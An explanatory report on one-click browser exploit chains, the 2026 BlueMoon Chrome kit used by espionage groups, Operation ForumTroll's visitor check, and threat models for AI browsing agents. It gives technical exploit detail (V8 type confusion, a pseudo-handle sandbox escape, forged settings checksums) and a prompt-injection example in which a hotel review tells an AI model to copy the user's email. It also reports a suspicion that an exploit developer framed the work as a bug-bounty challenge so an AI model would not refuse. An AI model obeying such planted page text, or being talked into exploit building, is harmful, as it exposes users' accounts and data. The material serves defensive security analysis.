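# One-Click Browser Exploits in the Wild and Threat Models for Automated Browsing

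## How opening a web page can compromise a computer

A one-click browser exploit takes over a computer or phone when its user opens a link. Loading the page is enough; the user doesn't have to download a file or approve a request. Spyware companies sell such attacks to governments, which tend to use them against a few chosen people. In summer 2025, a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received a link over WhatsApp from an unknown number. Investigators attributed it to Intellexa's Predator spyware, partly because of how the server behind the link behaved, according to Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025).

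### A page is a program

Visiting a website means running a stranger's code, because much of a web page is software. Fonts and images are passive files that the browser decodes and displays. HTML, JavaScript (the language of most page scripts) and WebAssembly (a compact format for faster code) are active content, which runs on the visitor's device. The W3C, which develops the web's technical standards, regards active content as the web's main attack surface.

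Browser makers split the browser into separate processes. A privileged browser process controls the windows, the address bar, permissions and stored passwords. Other processes, with far fewer rights, parse the pages and run their scripts. In Chrome these are called renderers, and Safari and Firefox have equivalents under other names. The operating system prevents a renderer from opening the user's files or starting programs, so the renderer has to send a request to the browser process. These restrictions make up the browser sandbox. Its designers expect attackers to take over a renderer sometimes, and the sandbox is meant to limit what they can do next.

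### From page load to malware

To take control of the whole computer, an attacker has to get past several barriers, and usually needs a different software flaw for each. A sequence of exploits that does this is called an exploit chain. Theori's *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* explains that most attacks on Chrome need at least two flaws, one to run code in a sandboxed process and one to escape the sandbox.

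The first script on an attack page is often a visitor check, which contains no exploit but determines whether the visitor should receive one. *How we protect users from 0-day attacks* (Stone and Lecigne, 2021) describes links that attackers emailed to targets in Armenia. The linked page collected the visitor's screen resolution, time zone, languages and browser plugins, which the attackers used to choose whom to attack. They had reason to be selective, since an exploit loses most of its value once a security researcher obtains a copy. At this stage, the attacker knows only what any website can learn about a visitor.

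The next step is to trigger a memory error. Browsers are written largely in C++, which leaves programmers to keep track of what each piece of memory contains, and they often make mistakes. In a type confusion, the program handles one kind of data as if it were another, such as a memory address as a plain number. In a use-after-free, it keeps using memory it has already given up. A page's script cannot normally access memory directly, but a hostile script can arrange its data so that the browser makes such a mistake, and can then read or change memory that should be out of its reach. Chrome has an extra barrier, the V8 sandbox, which confines the corruption to the region of memory where Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, keeps script data. The attacker needs a second flaw to get past it.

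Once past that barrier, the attacker controls the renderer and can run native code, meaning instructions that go straight to the processor, rather than only what the browser lets scripts do. The attacker can also forge the renderer's messages to the browser process or impersonate a browser extension's script, according to *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome. The attacker still cannot access the user's files at this stage.

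To escape the browser sandbox, the attacker needs a flaw in something the renderer communicates with, such as the browser process, a graphics process or the core of the operating system. *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome*, an April 2026 alert from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, describes such a flaw in Chrome's graphics code, which was useful only to an attacker who had already compromised the renderer. The agency also told users of Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi to update, because those browsers share Chromium's code. On a desktop computer, an attacker outside the sandbox can access roughly what the user's own programs can, including documents and saved logins.

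An ordinary user account still has limits. For example, it cannot alter protected system files. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can remove them. This step matters more on phones because each app has its own sandbox. The order of the steps also varies. BlueMoon, a kit that several espionage groups used in 2026, exploited a single Windows kernel flaw both to raise the renderer's privileges and to escape the sandbox, according to Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon*.

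The last stage installs malware that remains on the device. Before then, the attacker's code may exist only in the memory of running programs and disappear when they close. In commercial spyware, this malware is called the "agent". It gathers data from the device, can switch on the microphone and camera, and sends the results to the operator.

### Harm without an escape

An attacker who controls only the renderer can still steal valuable data. In a campaign Google found in March 2021, a group probably working for the Russian government sent links over LinkedIn to officials in western Europe. Stone and Lecigne report that the exploit, which targeted Safari on iPhones and iPads, switched off the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. It then collected login cookies for Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Facebook, Yahoo and other sites. These cookies keep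 a user signed in, so a thief who copies one may not need the password. The attack worked only on sites where the victim had an open session in Safari. It did not escape the sandbox or leave malware on the device.

Site isolation makes this kind of theft much harder. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, each renderer may handle data from only one site, and the browser process refuses its requests for anything else. Because phones have less memory, however, Chrome on Android isolates only some sites, chiefly those where the user has entered a password. Chromium also lists unfinished work on all platforms. For instance, a compromised renderer can send another site a request that carries the user's "SameSite" cookies, which browsers normally withhold from requests that come from elsewhere. The attacker may be unable to read the reply, but some requests cause harm as soon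 as the site receives them.

Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* already rate a flaw as high severity, the second-highest grade, if it lets an attacker run code inside the sandbox, and they set a target of getting the fix to all users in under 60 days. A full chain that leads out of the sandbox is rated critical.

### Clicks, drive-bys and zero-days

Attackers can deliver the same exploit chain in different ways. In a one-click attack, the attacker sends a link and persuades the target to open it, often by imitating a news article or a familiar website.

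A drive-by attack doesn't need a lure, because the exploit runs when the page loads, regardless of who the visitor is or how they got there. The attacker may have broken into a legitimate website, altered a script that the site loads from cloud storage, or bought an advertisement through an ordinary advertising network. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1189 Drive-by Compromise* lists these routes and describes attack pages that deliver the exploit only on a second visit. A watering hole is a legitimate site that an attacker has altered to reach its regular visitors, such as the staff of one industry. Drive-by attacks and attacks that use a lure can overlap, because a link in an email can lead to a page that would attack anyone who visited it.

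Zero-click attacks require no action from the target. Many exploit messaging apps such as iMessage or WhatsApp, which process incoming messages before anyone reads them. Amnesty International describes "zero-click" as a surveillance industry marketing term. The term also covers some attacks that use the browser. An attacker who controls a network can intercept an unencrypted web request made during ordinary browsing and silently redirect the device to an exploit page, which user training could not have prevented.

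A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before users can install a fix, however the attack is delivered, so even a fully updated device is vulnerable. Once the update is out, the flaw still works against people who have not installed it. Amnesty's definition also requires that the software's developer does not know of the flaw, while Google Threat Intelligence Group's requires that exploitation began before a patch was publicly available. BlueMoon's two Chrome flaws are hard to classify under these definitions because they were in the patch gap, the period when a fix is public in Chromium's source code but has not reached the released browser.

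Some researchers also use the label for flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Google Chrome SwiftShader Out-Of-Bound Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) is an example. The initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, published the flaw without a fix after the vendor twice said that it had no security impact.

### What "user interaction" means in a severity score

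Security advisories usually score a flaw from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends partly on whether the attack needs a user to take part. Version 3.1, still widely used, allows two answers, "none" and "required". The current version, 4.0, defined in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), allows three.

| Value in version 4.0 | What the user has to do | Example from FIRST |
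|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | An attacker sends packets to the target system |
| Passive | Something limited and involuntary, which undermines no protection | Using a website that someone has altered to show malicious content |
| Active | Specific, conscious steps, or steps that undermine a protection | Dismissing a security warning |

Opening a page counts as interaction, so a vulnerability labeled "user interaction required" may not require the victim to ignore warnings or run a strange program. In its SwiftShader advisory, the Zero Day Initiative says the target need only visit a malicious page or open a malicious file. Under CVSS version 4.0, a watering hole attack fits the "passive" value well. A link in a message is harder to classify because the victim clicks it deliberately without knowing what it will do.

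A user-interaction requirement lowers a flaw's CVSS score only modestly. OSV's *CVE-2026-85046* (2026), a public database entry for the first Chrome flaw in the BlueMoon chain, lists a score of 8.8 with interaction "required". CVSS version 3.1 multiplies four exploitability factors, and the one for interaction is 0.62 if the attack needs a user and 0.85 if it does not. All else equal, the same flaw would score 9.8 if it needed no visit. FIRST's definition of user interaction mentions both a "human user" and a "user-initiated process", which leaves some doubt about how to score a flaw when an AI agent opens the page.

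### Software that browses

Bots, programs that automate web use, made up 51% of web traffic in 2024, according to an industry figure cited in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026). These programs differ in ways that matter for security, above all in whether they run a page's scripts and whose accounts they can reach.

Crawlers fetch pages in bulk. Some gather text to train AI models, some build search indexes, and others look up a page when a chatbot needs it. A simple crawler downloads the page's text without running its scripts, so a JavaScript exploit can't run. Other crawlers load each page in a full browser, where the exploit can run.

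A scripted headless browser is a real browser that runs without a visible window. A program controls it through an automation framework such as Playwright, following steps that a programmer wrote in advance. People typically use one to test a website or collect data.

In a browsing agent, an AI model chooses each step of the user's task instead of following a fixed list. At each turn, the model receives a description of the page's structure, a screenshot or both, and responds with an action such as clicking, typing or going to another address. Software carries out the action in the browser, and the cycle repeats. Many agents use Chromium-based browsers, so they inherit Chrome's memory errors as well as its defences.

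Some agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, work in a remote browser on the provider's servers. An exploit there first compromises the remote machine, which is separate from the user's files, although the user may have signed in to some accounts on it. Other agents work in the user's own browser, either through an extension such as Claude for Chrome or in a browser with a built-in agent, such as ChatGPT Atlas or Perplexity's Comet. These agents can act in any account the user is signed in to in that browser.

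Websites cannot easily tell agents from people. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents against the bot detection of Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, and it detected only one. Their own classifier, which also used typing, scrolling and mouse movement, detected all seven. A visitor check that blocks ordinary bots might well let an agent through.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which older automated browsers are not. In this attack, an AI model follows text in the content it reads as if it were an instruction. For example, a hotel review might include an instruction for any AI assistant to open the user's email and copy out the latest message. The model receives the user's request and the page's text together, and may fail to distinguish the instructions it should follow from text it should only read. The attack needs no memory error, and the browser sandbox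 does not stop it, because the agent uses the browser's normal functions with the user's permissions.

### Threat models

A threat model states what an attacker can do, what needs protection and what its author assumes to be safe. In Chromium's document on compromised renderers, for example, the attacker already controls a renderer. The things to protect include other sites' cookies, passwords and stored data, as well as the address bar, which must not display a false address. Chrome's engineers assume, among other things, that the interface of DevTools, the browser's built-in panel for inspecting pages, is safe, since anyone who controlled it could read everything in the page anyway.

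The same exercise works for an everyday task, such as asking an agent in one's own browser to find a cheap flight. The attacker can publish web pages and buy advertisements, but has no access to the person's computer. The person wants to protect their email, bank account and files, and assumes that the browser is up to date, that its sandbox works, and that well-known travel sites are safe to open. The last assumption is the weakest, because the attacker can buy an advertisement on a travel site, and the agent will load it without leaving the sites the person trusts.

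## BlueMoon, a Chrome exploit kit shared by spy groups in 2026

In late August and early September 2026, at least four espionage groups sent links that could compromise a Windows computer through the newest version of Chrome then available. Installing browser updates promptly, the usual defense against exploits, was therefore not enough. The groups all used BlueMoon, an exploit kit, which is a packaged exploit chain that different attackers can deploy with their own malware. Proofpoint, a security company, found the kit in phishing emails and named it. Another company, Volexity, detected the attacks separately while monitoring phishing against non-governmental organizations (NGOs), according to CyberInsider.

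### The groups and their lures

Proofpoint first saw BlueMoon on 28 August, in emails from a group it calls TA412, also known as APT31 and Violet Typhoon. A 2024 US indictment linked this group to a front company created by a provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security. Three other groups used the kit within the next week. Their names begin with "UNK" because Proofpoint has not watched them long enough to give them permanent names.

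| Group | First seen using BlueMoon | Targets | What it installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA412 | 28 August | NGOs, mining companies and commodity traders in the US | GemStone, a browser extension disguised as Google Gemini |
| UNK_LateNight | 2 September | US aerospace companies | ShadowPad, a remote-control program common among Chinese state hackers |
| UNK_DoubleCheck | 2 September | A Vietnamese manufacturer | A program that downloads further malware |
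| UNK_QuietRacket | 3 September | Government, consulting and financial organizations in Indonesia and Singapore | Custom malware of unknown purpose |

Proofpoint considers UNK_LateNight aligned with China and suspects the same of UNK_QuietRacket. It has not attributed UNK_DoubleCheck to a country. The company directly observed fewer than 20 targeted organizations, but its researcher Mark Kelly thought the true number was probably much higher, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese espionage groups swarm to exploit triple-link chain of zero-days*.

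The emails suited the recipients' work. TA412 posed as students from several universities seeking internships, or wrote about an upcoming Association for Asian Studies conference. It sometimes built up a friendly correspondence before sending a link. UNK_LateNight sent aerospace companies requests for quotations, which their sales staff would expect to receive, with links to web addresses that imitated those of real aerospace firms. UNK_QuietRacket used Indonesian business conferences as a lure. UNK_DoubleCheck wrote about vaccination appointments from a Southeast Asian government email account that it had broken into, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed the fraud.

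Anyone who clicked TA412's link saw a loading page for several seconds while the exploit ran. The page then redirected the browser to a real website, such as GitHub or the Association for Asian Studies, so the link would have seemed slow but otherwise normal. UNK_LateNight prepared redirects to aerospace companies' websites, and UNK_QuietRacket sent visitors to the real site of the conference it was imitating.

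Memory corruption doesn't always succeed on the first attempt, and the loading page also gave BlueMoon's script time to try again. The script counted its attempts. A visitor who closed the page immediately may have avoided being compromised.

Some of the groups added a check of the visitor's operating system, and the kit itself checked the version of Windows. Proofpoint describes no check for whether a person was present, so a program that opened the link in a vulnerable browser would probably have received the same attack.

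### How the chain worked

BlueMoon combined two flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with one in Windows.

The chain began with a type confusion, CVE-2026-85046. V8 speeds up pages by translating frequently used JavaScript into machine instructions while the page is open. Its compilers make assumptions about the data so that those instructions run fast. For example, V8 tracks whether an array (an ordered list) holds small whole numbers or references to objects, and it sorts each kind with specialized code. An array usually changes only from a narrower kind to a more general one, but BlueMoon's script used an exception to this rule to change an array's kind in the middle of a sort. The compiled code then treated the object references as small whole numbers.

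A reference holds an object's location in memory. The script read references as numbers to learn where objects were. It could also make V8 treat a number as a reference to an object that didn't exist. The attackers used these two abilities to read and change data throughout the memory inside the V8 sandbox.

They left that region through CVE-2026-87491, a V8 sandbox escape. V8 also compiles WebAssembly into machine instructions and keeps records about each compiled module. Corrupting those records let the exploit overwrite compiled functions with the attackers' own instructions. The attackers then controlled the renderer but were still inside the browser sandbox.

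Their code then collected the Windows version and the renderer's privilege level and passed both to the script on the page. If the version was suitable, the script started an exploit for CVE-2026-85880, a flaw in Advanced Local Procedure Call, which Windows programs use to send messages to each other. According to CyberExperts, Microsoft describes the flaw as a heap overflow, an error in which software writes past the end of a block of memory.

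This exploit let the attackers read and change Windows kernel memory. They used that access to give the renderer a privilege meant to let debugging tools open and alter other programs. The renderer could then insert a few instructions into Chrome's browser process, which runs outside the sandbox. Those instructions ran a command that the attackers had set in advance. By default, the command downloaded and started a program.

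Proofpoint found this last step crude for such an advanced attack. Chrome does not normally open a command line, download an unfamiliar program into a temporary folder and run it, so security software had several chances to detect the attack.

### Why the kit needed an older version of Windows

The Windows exploit worked on several versions of Windows 10, the original 2021 release of Windows 11, and Windows Server 2019 and 2022. The script checked for these versions, and the exploit checked again before it ran. On a newer release of Windows 11, the attackers would have controlled only the renderer.

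This combination was odd because the browser exploits worked against the latest Chrome, while the Windows exploit worked only against older systems. Proofpoint takes it as a sign of haste. The Windows exploit's file has a 2025 compilation date that does not look forged, which suggests that the kit's developer added an existing tool to the new browser exploits. There were still many possible victims, because a substantial minority of desktop computers run Windows 10.

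The V8 type confusion affected far more machines. WA SOC's *Chromium V8 Type Confusion* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security operations center, lists Chrome on Windows, Mac and Linux as affected, along with Edge, Brave and Vivaldi. BlueMoon's later stages were built for Windows, so the kit as Proofpoint found it could not have taken over a Linux server running an automated browser. But an attacker who could escape Chrome's sandbox on Linux could have reused the same V8 flaw there.

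### The patch gap, date by date

A fix for Chrome can be public before it reaches the stable release that most people use. During this patch gap, anyone can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and try to exploit it. Proofpoint thinks BlueMoon's developer probably built both V8 exploits this way. A researcher had already reported the type confusion, so the developer did not have to discover it.

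| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | The fix for the type confusion enters Chromium's public code |
| 28 August | TA412 begins the first attacks that Proofpoint observed |
| 1 September | Volexity detects an attack with effectively the same exploit code |
| 2–3 September | The activity that Proofpoint observed reaches its peak |
| 3 September | Chrome's stable release fixes the type confusion |
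| 8 September | Chrome's stable release fixes the V8 sandbox escape, and Microsoft fixes the Windows flaw |

IntelFusions' *Four espionage groups shared one Chrome exploit kit* (2026) gives the dates of the Chrome releases. The type confusion was public for 27 days before users could install the fix. The first known attack came on day 21, so for the last six days attackers were exploiting a flaw that users could not fix by updating Chrome.

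The fix for the V8 sandbox escape was also public before the attacks, but it reached users 11 days after the first attack. By then, BlueMoon no longer worked on updated copies of Chrome, because the type confusion it needed to start had been fixed. But from 3 to 8 September, an attacker with another V8 memory flaw could still have used the escape in an up-to-date browser.

The Windows flaw had no public fix for attackers to study, so it was a zero-day in the ordinary sense. Microsoft no longer supports most of the affected versions, and some computers running them may never receive the September fix.

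Kelly said that a four-week gap had been "pretty reasonable" in the past because attackers rarely turned a public fix into a working exploit within that time (Martin, 2026, *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*). On 8 September, Google began moving Chrome to a two-week release cycle, partly to deliver security fixes sooner. If the August fix had reached users within two weeks, they would have had it by 21 August, a week before the first known attack. However, attackers can also work faster when they expect less time, and other Chromium-based products, including AI browsers, may add their own delays.

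Public warnings came too late to help the first targets. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the type confusion to its catalog of known exploited flaws on 4 September, a week after the first attack and a day after the fix, CyberExperts reports. According to *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* (Constantin, 2026), this was the sixth exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026. That is about one every six weeks, often enough that a threat model should not treat an updated browser as invulnerable.

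### GemStone, the fake Gemini extension

After escaping Chrome's sandbox, TA412 installed GemStone, a malicious Chrome extension that presents itself as an AI browsing companion from Google Gemini. A user who noticed it in a list of extensions might well have mistaken it for a real Google product.

The program that BlueMoon downloaded looked for Chrome, Edge, Brave and Vivaldi. It closed each browser it found, edited the settings file to add the extension, and reopened the browser with the user's previous tabs. Chromium-based browsers use checksums, short values calculated from protected settings, to try to detect such tampering. If a checksum does not match, the browser reverses the change or flags the extension. But everything needed to calculate a checksum is on the user's computer, so a program running outside the sandbox can produce a valid one for a setting it has changed. Researchers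 had published this technique before TA412 used it.

GemStone recorded what the user typed and pasted into web pages. It could also collect cookies from every cookie store it could access, along with other data that websites save in the browser. Login cookies might let the attackers into accounts without a password or a fresh login code. GemStone regularly sent its latest records, including up to 500 keystroke entries, to the attackers' server.

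The operators could also take a screenshot of the current tab, or supply a list of keywords and have GemStone take a screenshot whenever a page contained a match. Another command let them send web requests of their choice from the victim's browser. GemStone checked its server for new commands every 30 seconds or every hour, depending on a setting.

None of this required further exploits. An extension with enough permissions can read pages from several sites after the browser has decrypted them and the user has signed in, and site isolation does not prevent this. The same would apply if an AI agent did the typing, since the extension records input to the page.

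### One source, several users

The groups had different targets, malware and servers, but their exploit code was nearly identical. Kelly told Martin that the groups could not have developed it separately, because the variable names and comments matched. Some groups had removed the comments, encoded parts of the code or packed everything into one file, but the exploit chain was the same.

Proofpoint does not know how the groups got the kit. A commercial supplier may have sold it to several of them, or an organization close to the Chinese state may have distributed it. Both explanations have some precedent. Martin writes that a private developer sold ShadowPad, the malware that UNK_LateNight installed, to multiple state customers. Several Chinese groups have also exploited the same flaws in Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint server software shortly before patches came out.

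The approaching patch may explain why the groups moved quickly and shared the exploit. A Chrome exploit is normally valuable enough to protect, but this one was about to lose much of its value. In every case Proofpoint observed, the attackers set up the delivery websites on the day of the campaign or in the days just before.

*Volexity spots another China-aligned threat group exploiting Chrome and Microsoft defects* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Volexity sees a coordinated effort among Chinese hacking groups. Proofpoint is more cautious and says the kit may also have users outside China, since it has not attributed all the activity. The matching code is strong evidence of a common source but weaker evidence of coordination, because a vendor with several customers would leave the same traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that different groups also shared the iPhone exploit kits Coruna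 and DarkSword.

### Fake websites and further spread

Proofpoint believed that two groups had used BlueMoon besides the four it described. Volexity also reported groups that used the kit, but security companies name groups independently, so some of these may be the same as Proofpoint's. One of Volexity's groups, UTA0560, which it detected on 1 September, used the kit to install malware called GRIMWEDGE.

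*Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2* (Cash and Lancaster, 2026) reports that UTA0565, the third group in Volexity's count, used the kit on 3 and 4 September. One of its emails asked Asian government bodies to support Chow Hang-tung, an imprisoned Hong Kong activist, and linked to a copy of the news site China Digital Times. Another impersonated the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, and linked to a misspelled version of its web address.

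The fake think tank site loaded most of its content from the real one, while an invisible frame (a page embedded within the page) ran BlueMoon. Visitors could read a convincing website during the attack, with no loading screen or redirect to make them suspicious. An AI agent asked to summarize the page would have found ordinary think tank material while its browser also ran the hidden frame.

UTA0565 left the exploits largely unchanged but replaced the crude final step. Its version downloaded the malware within the browser process, removed the label that Windows puts on files from the internet, and started the malware without the command line that earlier versions used. The malware, CLEANGULP, was new to Volexity and posed as a Chrome cleanup tool.

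The V8 sandbox escape and the Windows flaw were still unpatched during these attacks. Cash and Lancaster describe the type confusion as unpatched too, but Chrome's fix for it came out on 3 September. Anyone who installed it that day would have been safe from the kit on 4 September.

Volexity also found web addresses that UTA0565 had probably used in similar campaigns. Some were aimed at media and corporate training organizations, and others were connected with searches for halal restaurants. In late September, Volexity judged that BlueMoon was probably used much more widely than the two companies had seen. Proofpoint expected criminals seeking money to adopt the kit as well. They would have to rely on people who had not updated, but would not need to develop a browser exploit themselves.

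### Did AI help to write it?

BlueMoon's code contained an unusual amount of material from its development. Long comments recorded what had failed in earlier versions, what the developer had changed, and which constraints later changes had to respect. The script produced detailed logs and included a request for testers to "please send the full log back". One comment referred to a "handover" document in Markdown, a simple text format. AI coding agents often write such documents so that a later session or a different model can continue the work.

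The code also referred to v8CTF, a Google program that pays researchers for exploits against V8. The developer may have been working on an entry, or may have described the work to an AI model as a legitimate security challenge so that the model would not refuse to help.

Proofpoint considers all this consistent with AI assistance but not proof of it. Human programmers also write logs, detailed comments and handover notes. The evidence does not show which parts an AI model might have written, or whether it solved the hard problems or only tidied and documented the code. It also provides little information about the Windows exploit, which seems to have existed since 2025.

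Other evidence from 2026 makes AI assistance plausible. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), which covers January to June, reports that China-aligned groups used generative AI to improve exploits and build malware by repeatedly prompting a model for changes. Google Threat Intelligence Group had predicted that attackers would use AI to speed up exploit development in 2026. Kelly said that people on Twitter were already using AI to turn Chromium's public fixes into working exploits, and that models were good at it because the code is open source. A fix shows the model roughly where the bug is, and running the exploit shows whether it works.

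Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how three people working part-time built a browser exploit chain in 2026. They finished exploits for Chrome's renderer within two weeks of finding the flaws, which they reported to Google. They demonstrated a full chain on Windows in early May, then worked occasionally for about two more weeks to raise its reliability to nearly 100%. The member who found the flaws had almost no previous experience of browser research. Calif estimates that a top offensive security firm would once have needed six months to a year of mostly full-time work. That estimate does not measure how much any AI tool contributed, but the two weeks the team needed for the renderer exploits is shorter than the 27-day gap that BlueMoon's developer had.

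## Operation ForumTroll and its test for real visitors, 2025

A Chrome attack from March 2025 checked whether a visitor was a person or a program, which BlueMoon did not do as far as is known. The check was probably meant to keep the exploit away from automated scanners. The attackers sent fake invitations to the Primakov Readings, an international forum on politics and economics. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, detected the infections and named the campaign Operation ForumTroll.

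### The invitations

The emails went to media outlets, universities, research centers, government bodies and financial institutions in Russia. They had no language errors and read like genuine invitations. According to Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll* (2025), each contained two links, supposedly to the forum's program and registration form. Both led to the attackers' website, and opening either one in Chrome or another Chromium-based browser infected a Windows computer with no further action from the user. The latest version of Chrome was vulnerable because the attackers had a zero-day for escaping its sandbox. Google fixed the vulnerability on 25 March.

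The attackers personalized each link, so they could track which recipients they had infected. The links also stopped working soon after the attackers sent them. When Kaspersky began its analysis, the site no longer held an exploit and instead redirected visitors to the real Primakov Readings website. If an employee had forwarded the email to a security team a few days late, the team would have seen a link that appeared harmless.

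The same group restricted its links further in October 2025, when it offered Russian political scientists a fake plagiarism report. *Operation ForumTroll continues* reports that when Kaspersky's researchers tried to download the file, they saw a message in Russian indicating that the link had probably been for one use only. Visitors without Windows saw a request to try again from a Windows computer. Later stages of the attack had a similar limit, with error messages such as "You are already blocked". The campaign used no browser exploit and was not a one-click attack, since victims had to download an archive and open a shortcut inside it.

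A single-use link makes an attack hard to study, because the intended victim's visit uses it up. But many organizations scan incoming email, and a scanner could use up the link before the victim clicks it. A check that recognizes scanners would help attackers avoid this, although Kaspersky does not report that the March links were limited to one visit.

### The visitor check, step by step

In March, the page first ran a small script that Kaspersky calls the validator. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* explains how it worked.

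The script received random data from the attackers' server and calculated the data's SHA-256 hash, a short value that is always the same for the same data. Because the data was random, a scanner could not have passed by repeating an answer from an earlier visit. Any computer can calculate a hash on its main processor, but this script used the graphics processor through a browser feature called WebGPU, with code the attackers took from a public project.

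The script then verified the hash. Some email security systems follow links and run a page's scripts in a program that imitates a browser. Such a program may handle ordinary JavaScript but lack WebGPU, and would then fail the check. Kaspersky thinks the check was mainly meant to exclude these systems. It also suggests that the next exploit may have attacked WebGPU or needed it to work, in which case the attackers would have had to check for it anyway.

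A correct hash does not prove that a person is present. It may not even prove that the computer has a graphics processor, since software can imitate one. An analyst who understood the script could probably have calculated the hash another way and reported a pass. The check was therefore better suited to stopping general-purpose scanners than a researcher studying this particular page, although the links expired quickly and left such a researcher little time.

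Next, the script generated a new private and public key. It sent the server the public key, the result of the hash check and the identifier for that infection. This began an elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each side combines its own private key with the other's public key. Both sides compute the same secret, but someone who only records the messages cannot work it out.

If the visitor passed, the server replied with a key for AES-GCM, a standard encryption method. The shared secret presumably protected this key on its way to the browser. Even companies that decrypt and record their employees' web traffic to investigate attacks later would have recorded only an encrypted exploit, unless they had also captured the key from the browser's memory. A visitor who failed the check received no key, so saving a copy of the page would not have helped to decrypt the exploit.

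The browser used the key to decrypt the next stage of the attack, which the attackers had hidden in what looked like requests for a popular script library and font files. Many websites load such files, so the requests would not have stood out in a log. A scanner without the key would have found no readable exploit code.

### The missing first exploit

The hidden stage was presumably the exploit that took control of the renderer, but Kaspersky never obtained it. Its software had caught nearly all the other main stages on the attacked computers. Kaspersky's technical post *Operation ForumTroll*, which has the same title as its first announcement, explains that capturing the missing exploit would have meant waiting for another wave of attacks and exposing users to infection.

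As a result, Kaspersky could not identify the flaw that began the attack or confirm that Google had fixed it. Kaspersky points out that fixing the sandbox escape blocked the whole chain. However, the group might still have combined its first exploit with a different escape, or used the first exploit alone to steal data from inside the renderer, as the attackers did in the 2021 Safari campaign.

### How the attackers escaped the sandbox

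The sandbox escape, CVE-2025-2783, was a logic error in which the programmers had overlooked a case. It involved handles, the numbers Windows programs use to refer to things such as open files and other programs. A handle also carries permission to do certain things with the object, and it works only in the process that holds it. Chrome's renderers are not allowed to pass handles to each other, so the browser process asks Windows to copy the sender's handle and gives the copy to the recipient.

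Windows also has pseudo-handles, which are fixed numbers whose meaning depends on the code using them, just as the meaning of "me" depends on the speaker. The number -1 means the current process, and -2 means the current thread, one of the sequences of instructions running inside that process.

The attackers made the renderer send itself a message through the browser process, with -2 in place of a real handle. Chrome checked for -1 but not for -2, so the browser process called Windows to copy the handle. In Windows, -2 refers to the calling thread, and the renderer therefore received a real handle to a thread in the browser process. The attackers could then pause that thread, change what it would do next and restart it to run their code outside the sandbox.

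The exploit puzzled Kaspersky's researchers at first because it did nothing obviously malicious or forbidden. The mistake with the handle involved no memory corruption, so writing Chrome in a memory-safe language would not have prevented it. Alex Gough, who works on Chrome's security, expects logic errors to remain after Google has fixed all the memory errors. Gough's *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)* also discusses a second logic error in Chrome on Windows, CVE-2025-4609, and the protections Google added afterwards.

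After the Chrome flaw became known, Firefox's developers found a similar weakness in Firefox that also affected only Windows. Mozilla (2025) released a fix on 27 March.

### The spyware and its maker

Once outside the sandbox, the attackers installed spyware that Kaspersky calls LeetAgent. It recorded keystrokes and searched for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Kaspersky traced LeetAgent back to 2022 and found other attacks in which it had launched a more advanced program whose code contained the name "Dante". Memento Labs, an Italian company formerly called Hacking Team, had presented a surveillance product with that name at a 2023 conference for police and intelligence agencies.

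The attackers did not use Dante in the March campaign. Kaspersky links the campaign to Memento Labs because Dante contains code similar to that in the sandbox escape and the program that loaded LeetAgent. This is good evidence of who made the tools but not of who used them. Kaspersky could not determine who had commissioned the attacks, according to The Record's *Italian-made spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian systems*.

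In *Team46 and TaxOff*, Pyzhov and Lunin of Positive Technologies, another Russian company, attribute the attack to a group they call Team46 and say that it installed a program called Trinper. Trinper may well be LeetAgent under another name. Both companies describe a loader that can use a firmware identifier to tie the malware to one computer, and that runs the malware only inside certain Windows processes.

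### Would the check exclude a browsing agent?

The validator tested the browser, not the person using it. As Kaspersky describes it, the script did not look for mouse movements or typing, or ask the visitor to solve a puzzle. If an agent opened the page in an ordinary browser with WebGPU, the script would run just as it would for a person and produce the correct hash. This is an inference from how the check worked, since Kaspersky did not test it on agents.

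Attackers who wanted to exclude agents would need a different check. For their FP-Agent study, Wang and colleagues built a website that recorded details of each visitor's browser and behavior, then had seven agents use it to book a flight, shop, and reply to a forum discussion. Five were commercial products (ChatGPT Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Manus), and two were open source (Browser Use and Skyvern).

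Each agent completed 1,000 runs. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers, which produced 546 records. The researchers trained a classifier to identify each visitor as either a person or a specific one of the seven agents. It could use 418 features of the browser and device, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and 50 features of the visitor's behavior.

The table gives the classifier's F1 scores, which fall when it misses cases or raises false alarms. A perfect score is 1. For the last column, the researchers trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

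| Information used | Same tasks in training and testing | New task in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and device | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behavior | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Behavior distinguished the agents from people when the tasks were familiar. People moved the mouse pointer continuously across the page, while all seven agents jumped straight to where they clicked. Some agents pasted text or filled in fields directly. Those that pressed keys averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, typing much faster and more regularly than the students. However, the scores based on behavior alone fell sharply on a new task, so a site would need training data that resembled its own visitors' behavior.

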